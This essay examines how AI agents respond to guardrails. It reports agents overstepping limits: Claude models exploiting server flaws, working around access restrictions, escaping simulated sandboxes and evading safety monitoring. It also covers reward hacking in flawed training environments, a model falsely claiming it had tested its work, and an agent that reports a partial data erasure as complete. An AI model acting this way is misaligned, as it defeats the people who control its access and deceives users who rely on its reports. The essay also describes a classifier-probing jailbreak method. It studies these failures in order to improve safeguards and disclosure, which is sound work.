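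Both agents start with the same call, so a guardrail that checks each call separately can't distinguish them. It would need a record of the first purchase when it checks the second. A rule about total spending with each supplier would catch this evasion, but someone has to think of it in advance.

The test also requires the agent to know why a limit exists. An error such as "permission denied" doesn't include the reason, and the agent may guess wrong. If the answer depends on the reason and the agent doesn't know it, the agent should ask or stop.

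### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites and servers. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories. The second column below applies the test above and isn't Anthropic's assessment.

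| What Claude did | Was it an evasion? |
|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Yes. The server's owner would have blocked it. |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have | Not necessarily. Claude should have held back, but there may have been no limit in its way. |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access key or a fee | Yes. The owner wanted only authorised or paying users to have the data. |
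| Got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages | It depends on why the limits exist. |

Getting around a limit in a page-fetching tool could be harmless if the limit exists only to prevent technical errors, but it is an evasion if the limit exists to stop private data from leaking.

The form category includes a case from 18 July that Fortune described in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. This looks more like a failure to recognise a serious action than a habit of getting past blocks.

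Other cases give more reason to worry that revising turns into working around limits. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that in many of these cases Claude's task was ambiguous or impossible. The company has observed that models given impossible tasks pursue unintended and sometimes misaligned strategies. If there is no legitimate way to complete a task, an agent that keeps looking for one can only fail or evade its limits.

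Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September, some of which involved unauthorised access to real computer systems. Some of the October cases involved US government websites, so Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. The Philadelphia police stressed that homicide cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

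Anthropic had already cut internet access for some of its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations, and has now cut it for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can stop such workarounds. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, the company's new tooling blocked every case in the report. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so blocking them is a minimum requirement and gives little evidence that the tooling would stop new kinds of workaround.

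As Rijo points out, the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, does give a figure for an earlier model. Monitoring found that the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, or individual outputs. But most completions probably don't run into a restriction. If one in 250 did, the model could have circumvented the restriction in up to one in 40 of those.

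The October report shows that capable agents sometimes evade limits, but it doesn't show that learning to revise causes this. Establishing that would require comparing agents trained to revise with similar agents trained to stop.

### When a search tool refuses

Search tools usually return their best matches, even if none answers the question. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what agents do when the tool returns no passages instead. They used 557 questions and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and hid every passage that contained the answer. In place of the remaining passages, the tool returned a message saying that it had found no reliable results and that the collection might not contain the information. Agents could search up to eight times before answering or giving up.

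The table shows how often agents abstained, for example by answering "unknown". In the last column, the tool worked normally, but the system prompt instructed the agent to answer "unknown" if it had no supporting evidence.

| Agents | Ordinary tool | Tool that refuses | Ordinary tool and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 83.7% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 3.2% | 17.3% |

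Answering after a refusal doesn't show that the stronger models ignore limits, because the tool's message only reports a failed search and doesn't forbid anything. An agent that knows the answer anyway may reasonably give it. After a refusal, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory. They also gave wrong or hedged answers to about 43%, which is a serious problem of overconfidence, not disobedience.

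The smaller models' high abstention rate isn't evidence that they respect limits either. Qwen3-8B answered only about 4% of the questions correctly from memory with the ordinary tool, so it had little knowledge to use when the search failed.

The instruction in the system prompt is closer to a real limit. Even with it, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 correctly answered 27% of the questions when no passage they had seen contained the answer. This suggests they sometimes broke the instruction, but the tool still returned irrelevant passages in this condition, and the models may have mistaken some for evidence.

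The results are more informative about where to put an instruction. Chandradevan and colleagues also added a sentence to the tool's message, suggesting that the model try another query or answer "unknown". Haiku 4.5's abstention rate rose from 57% to 81%, but Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reached only about 6%, compared with 17.3% with the system prompt. This may be because developers train newer models to distrust instructions in tool results, as a defence against prompt injection. If so, the same training could weaken a guardrail whose explanations for blocking actions appear in tool results, as they do in Claude Code's auto mode.

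### Training that rewards finished tasks

If reinforcement learning rewards an agent only for finishing the task, an undetected evasion earns as much as a legitimate revision.

Suppose that after a block, a legitimate alternative finishes the task 40% of the time and an evasion finishes it 70% of the time. These numbers are invented. If a finished task earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the agent learns to evade. Now let developers detect a share d of the evasions and give those a reward of 0. The average reward for evading becomes:

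0.7 × (1 − d)

This falls below 0.4 once developers detect more than 43% of evasions.

Impossible tasks are worse because every legitimate response earns 0, so evading has a higher average reward unless developers detect every evasion. To change this, they have to penalise the evasions they detect or reward the agent for reporting that it can't finish. If they detect half of the evasions and don't penalise them, an honest report has to earn more than 0.35.

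Search-R1, an open model trained to answer questions by searching, had a reward of this kind. It was rewarded for answers that exactly matched the correct one and never for "unknown". In tests by Chandradevan and colleagues, Search-R1 abstained on fewer than 1% of the unanswerable questions. When the tool refused, it searched more, and in 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, its reasoning included a finding it had never received. Search-R1 was built on a different model from the Qwen3 agents, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

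Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Reinforcement learning trains models on practice tasks called environments, and the company found that flawed ones, where a model can cheat or can't succeed without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. To test the link, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating.

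Anthropic then put the model in simulated scenarios, some based on real security incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity scenarios.

The before-and-after comparison makes a causal link credible. But because this training rewarded cheating, the comparison shows only that a habit of evasion can spread from practice tasks to other situations, not that rewarding legitimate revisions has the same effect. The 80 environments were also far worse than a normal mix, although in a spring 2026 review Anthropic flagged over 10% of its production environments for problems that included cheating and broken tasks. Anthropic doesn't believe that cheating in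 training is the only cause of the incidents.

In a September 2026 assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that the models never deviated from trying to solve their exercises and sometimes tried to stop. This fits a model that is too committed to its task better than one that disregards every limit. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

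Correcting the reward can create new problems. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor, and Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training to reduce that incentive. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training after noticing, among other things, that a model kept adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. An agent rewarded for reporting impossible tasks could similarly start giving up on difficult ones.

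### Good faith, retry caps and fixed rules

Developers can instruct a blocked agent to look for another way to help the user only if the person who set the limit would accept it. If the agent finds none, it should stop and report. This is more useful than the blanket ban on retries in *SHE*, and it works best when the guardrail gives the reason for the block. A message such as "Other teams need these files" helps the agent far more than "permission denied".

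Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The prompt in the July incidents made a false claim of this kind, and Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real.

Good faith has a weakness, because an agent that reasons about the purpose of a limit can also convince itself that the limit doesn't apply. Anthropic's preliminary investigation identified motivated reasoning as one of two main failures in those incidents. The models initially believed that their environment was simulated, and they may have interpreted contrary evidence in a way that preserved this belief.

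One safeguard is for the agent to use a limit's purpose only to rule out more actions, never to permit one that the wording forbids. On the server, the agent could infer that emptying the files is as bad as deleting them, but not that deleting them is fine because they look worthless. If the wording seems too strict, the agent has to ask someone who can change it.

A cap on retries doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. It would prevent little useful work in a system like TRIAD, where most updates needed only one more round. But a cap limits revisions and evasions alike, and an evasion may succeed on the first retry. The cap should count all attempts at the same result, even through different tools, and the system has to respond when the agent reaches it. In auto mode, unattended agents now keep working past the limit.

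For a few limits, a single block should end the task. Access controls, safety monitoring and other people's computer systems are good candidates, because legitimate work rarely requires getting around them. In Anthropic's test environments, a classifier now blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access.

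A mistaken stop is easy to notice and correct, as with fail-safe defaults. It does little harm in a test but could leave a live migration half finished, so rules that require stopping should be few, and the agent should know them before it starts. Where possible, developers should remove the means of breaking these rules, as Anthropic did when it disconnected its evaluations from the internet.

None of these measures makes an impossible task possible. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to confirm beforehand that every challenge is solvable. Ordinary users often can't do that, so training shouldn't penalize their agents for reporting failure.

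### An experiment to separate the two habits

Researchers could start with four copies of one model and leave the first unchanged. They would train the other three on the same tasks, in which a guardrail blocks the obvious action, but with different rewards:

| Copy | What earns a reward |
|---|---|
| Stopping | Reporting the block and ending the task |
| Revising | Finishing by a route that respects the limit, or stopping if there is none |
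| Finishing | Finishing by any route |

All four copies would then work on new tasks in an isolated simulation, with tools and limits they had not encountered in training. Some tasks would have a legitimate alternative, some only an evasive one, and some both. People who know the purpose of each limit would label each alternative as legitimate or evasive beforehand, without knowing which copy would take it.

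The most important tasks are those that can only be completed by evading a limit. If the revising copy evades more often on these tasks than the unchanged and stopping copies, then even carefully rewarded revision encourages evasion. If only the finishing copy evades more often, the problem is rewarding the agent for finishing without checking how it finished. Tasks with a legitimate alternative would show how much useful work the stopping copy leaves undone. Researchers would need about 430 tasks per copy to distinguish a 5% evasion rate from a 10% rate.

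Evaluators should also vary whether the agent has reason to believe it is being monitored. An agent that respects limits only when observed has learned to avoid getting caught, but it would still get a perfect score on a test with a visible monitor.

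## Whether the user must be told what was changed

An agent that revises an action can respect every limit and still mislead its user by presenting the result as what the user asked for. A refusal is less likely to mislead because the user usually knows the work isn't done. When the agent has narrowed the action, the result looks finished and the user has no reason to check it.

Suppose a former customer asks a company to erase all their personal data, and an employee gives the job to an agent. The agent finds records in the customer database, the support archive and a mailing list. Another team owns the mailing list, so the agent rightly leaves it alone and deletes the rest. It reports, "I have deleted the customer's data." The employee writes to the customer to confirm that everything is gone, and a month later the customer gets a marketing email.

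If the agent had refused the whole job, the employee would have known that the data was still there. If the agent had narrowed the job in the same way but mentioned the mailing list, the employee could have asked the other team to remove the address before writing to the customer.

Users will find out about some revisions without being told. When an agent deletes only a few old logs, the user soon notices that the disk is still nearly full. There is no such sign when the agent leaves an address on a mailing list.

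A guardrail can also cause an honest agent to misinform the user. If the guardrail swaps one call for another and returns an ordinary success message, the agent will report that the original call went through. The guardrail therefore has to tell the agent what changed so that the agent can tell the user, as MENTOR does when it returns the broken rule with its suggested repair.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

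In June 2026, Anthropic tried to hide a restriction from its users but gave up within days. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), the launch post described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Claude Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests instead, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

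Anthropic described a fourth safeguard only in Fable 5's 319-page system card. It covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building their training infrastructure. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. The possible methods included altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and fine-tuning a small part of the model.

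Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, which implies that a few customers would have been heavily affected. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. AI developers probably send more than average, so the real share would have been lower, but still far above 0.03%.

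The company imposed the restriction because Fable 5 might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but that rule does little to stop people willing to break it.

Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the backlash, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

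*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that criticism began within hours. Some of it had little to do with secrecy. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while weakening it for others. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert objected both to losing access and to the underhand way Anthropic removed it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* separates the two complaints more clearly. It accepts the visible filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and treats the hidden filter as the damaging part.

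The secrecy also affected people who may never have triggered the safeguard. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes AI safety researchers who hesitated to use the model at all because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger it.

Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives. The system card, as revised on 11 June, describes the replacement. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Opus model, and the user is told which model answered. Developers who use the API get a refusal that states the category of reason by default, but can opt in to an automatic fallback that the response records. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of restriction.

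### What carries over to a cautious agent

The Fable 5 safeguard was a restriction Anthropic designed to make certain help worse, whereas an agent that spares the mailing list is being cautious and trying to do as much of the job as it safely can. Much of the anger at the safeguard was also about a company limiting its competitors, which is not an issue in the erasure example.

The difficulty of interpreting a disappointing result does apply here. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 88%. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its trials, which plausibly explains the gap. If the safeguards had been hidden, an outside tester would probably have concluded that Fable 5 was a slightly weaker model.

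Users also can't correct mistakes that are hidden from them. When they see a false alarm, they can complain, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* says such complaints made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. It also warns that a silent safeguard could grow in scope without outsiders noticing. An agent that wrongly treats the mailing list as off limits could skip it in every erasure request for a year, because nobody would know that a permission needed fixing.

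### What the developers ask of their models

*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a passage on partial help from the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. If Claude helps with all or part of a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short, rather than give a deliberately weaker response while implying that it can do no better. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it must disclose that it isn't helping. In the erasure example, the agent would have to tell the user that it skipped the mailing list, but it could decline to explain why.

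These rules govern Claude's choices, but the hidden safeguard altered the model from outside, so Claude didn't have to decide to deceive anyone. The user still got a weakened answer that looked like a full effort, which the passage is meant to prevent.

OpenAI's current Model Spec, from October 2026, makes honesty and transparency one of its five values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises this as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An August update had added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026), and the October version revised the guidance on communicating side effects (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). This openness matters more now that OpenAI trains its models with safe completions, which often leave something out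 on purpose.

A true report may still mislead the user. "I deleted the records in the customer database and the support archive" is true, but an employee who has never heard of the mailing list would think all the records had been deleted. Anthropic's wording handles this case better because it requires the shortfall to be clear. OpenAI's value of human agency, which includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, also supports making the shortfall clear.

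### How drivers experienced a filter's corrections

People's reactions to a filter that changes their actions are easier to study in a car than in an office. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), 83 volunteers raced a simulated car around the Silverstone circuit, using a real steering wheel and pedals. The study compared two filters that relied on the same learned estimate of danger.

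The "last-resort" filter switches to a fallback at the last moment, like the F-16's. The "human-centred" filter picks the closest acceptable action to the driver's own:

minimise ‖u − driver's input‖² subject to Q(u) ≥ γV

V and Q are the same safety values as in ReGuard. V is the value of the car's present state, and Q(u) is the value of taking action u next. The constant γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If V is 2 m and γ is 0.9 (invented values), the action must have a Q of at least 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 m. The filter therefore starts making small corrections well before the car is in serious danger.

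The three groups had similar driving experience. The human-centred filter group had 29 people, the last-resort filter group had 29 and the group with no filter had 25. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes under their group's condition, then five more without help. Before the middle session, they heard only that they might receive AI assistance. After each session, they rated statements such as "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race" on a five-point scale.

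The human-centred filter was active for 30.3% of the driving time and the last-resort filter for 19.7%. But the human-centred filter changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305, where moving one control through its full range counts as 2). Drivers using it reported a significantly stronger sense of control, a smoother drive and more satisfaction than those using the last-resort filter. They also left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

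Drivers with the human-centred filter felt about as much in control as drivers with no filter. The difference was not statistically significant, though the groups were small enough that a modest loss of felt control could have gone undetected. This result supports minimal intervention, but it also suggests that a person's sense of control doesn't reliably show how much a filter has changed. Small corrections that feel natural to a driver could be the kind that users most easily overlook in a tool call.

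The experiment can't show whether disclosure matters, because both filters used on-screen arrows to show the direction and size of every correction as it happened. Drivers could also watch the car respond, whereas the employee in the erasure example has only the agent's report. Some of the ratings probably also reflected expectations, since even drivers without a filter rated how trustworthy and predictable their AI assistant was.

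Oh and colleagues mention lane-keeping systems, a kind of filter found in ordinary cars. These systems reduce lane departures, but some make the car bounce between the lane markings, so some drivers switch them off.

### What disclosure costs

A notice takes attention but doesn't have to stop the work. The racing arrows appeared while the driver kept driving, and Oh and colleagues used no sounds because they might distract people at high speed. An agent can similarly collect its changes and present them once at the end. It should interrupt earlier only if the user is about to rely on something it left out. If it reports every trivial change, users may learn to skip the notices, as they do with approval prompts.

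A useful test is whether the user would act differently if they knew about the change. The employee would contact the marketing team, so the agent should mention the mailing list in its report. If the agent opened the database in read-only mode while it searched, a line in the log is enough.

A more serious problem with telling the user is that it can help attackers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps rewriting a prompt according to whether a classifier flags it. A visible flag gives the attacker a clear signal after every attempt, while a slightly worse answer is hard to score. Withholding the reason for the flag helps only a little, because the method needs only a yes or no.

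Even so, Anthropic had chosen visible safeguards for cybersecurity and biology from the start, although misuse in those fields could be more dangerous. Secrecy is also less useful for tool calls than for text, because a user who wants to know whether a guardrail narrowed a deletion can often list the remaining files. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user, so the agent can inform the user without replying to the attacker. The case for silence is strongest for a model that answers anonymous, possibly hostile users, and very weak for an agent working for a company's own staff.

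Disclosure can also mean more false positives, if Anthropic is right that hidden safeguards can be targeted more narrowly. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. Opus 4.8 did the work well enough that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without being told. Such a false positive is a nuisance, but a user who knows about it can report it or take the question to another model.

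### What a sufficient notice contains

The employee needs to know what the agent did, what it left undone, and how to get the rest done. A sufficient report would be:

"I deleted the customer's records from the customer database and the support archive. Their address is still on the marketing team's mailing list, which I don't have permission to change. I suggest waiting to confirm the erasure until that team has removed it. Shall I ask them to remove it?"

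The agent should mention any unfinished work near the top of its report, since the user may not read a long report to the end. If the reason for a change is sensitive, the agent can give a general category instead, as Anthropic does for developers, but it must still say how the change affected the result.

A program should generate the factual part of the notice by comparing the proposed call with the one that ran, because agents' own accounts aren't reliable enough. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, in one case, claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it hadn't. If an agent narrows its plan before making any call, the program would have to compare the result with the user's request instead, which is harder.

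The notice also has to reach the user. When a developer builds an app on Fable 5 and opts in to automatic fallback, the record of the fallback goes to the developer's software. The app's user sees it only if the developer displays it. A user can also miss the notice when one agent delegates work to another and passes on only the result.

### A study that varies the notice

A user study would have to vary what people are told about the change while keeping the agent's actions the same. Participants could handle erasure requests through an agent that sometimes leaves a mailing list untouched. One group would get no notice, a second would find the change only in a log, a third would see one sentence about it at the top of the agent's report, and a fourth would also get the reason and a suggested next step.

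The main measure would be how often participants tell the customer that everything is gone when it isn't. Detecting a fall from 50% to 30% would take about 95 people per group, more than the whole racing study had. Researchers should also include requests that the agent completes in full, to test whether notices make people doubt finished work. Some participants should receive dozens of trivial notices before an important one, because a notice that works at first may stop working after a month.

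A separate test is needed to measure how much telling users about changes helps attackers. Security testers would try to get past three versions of the same safeguard: one that shows a visible flag, one that gives a generic notice and one that gives no notice. Researchers would count the attempts each version withstood.
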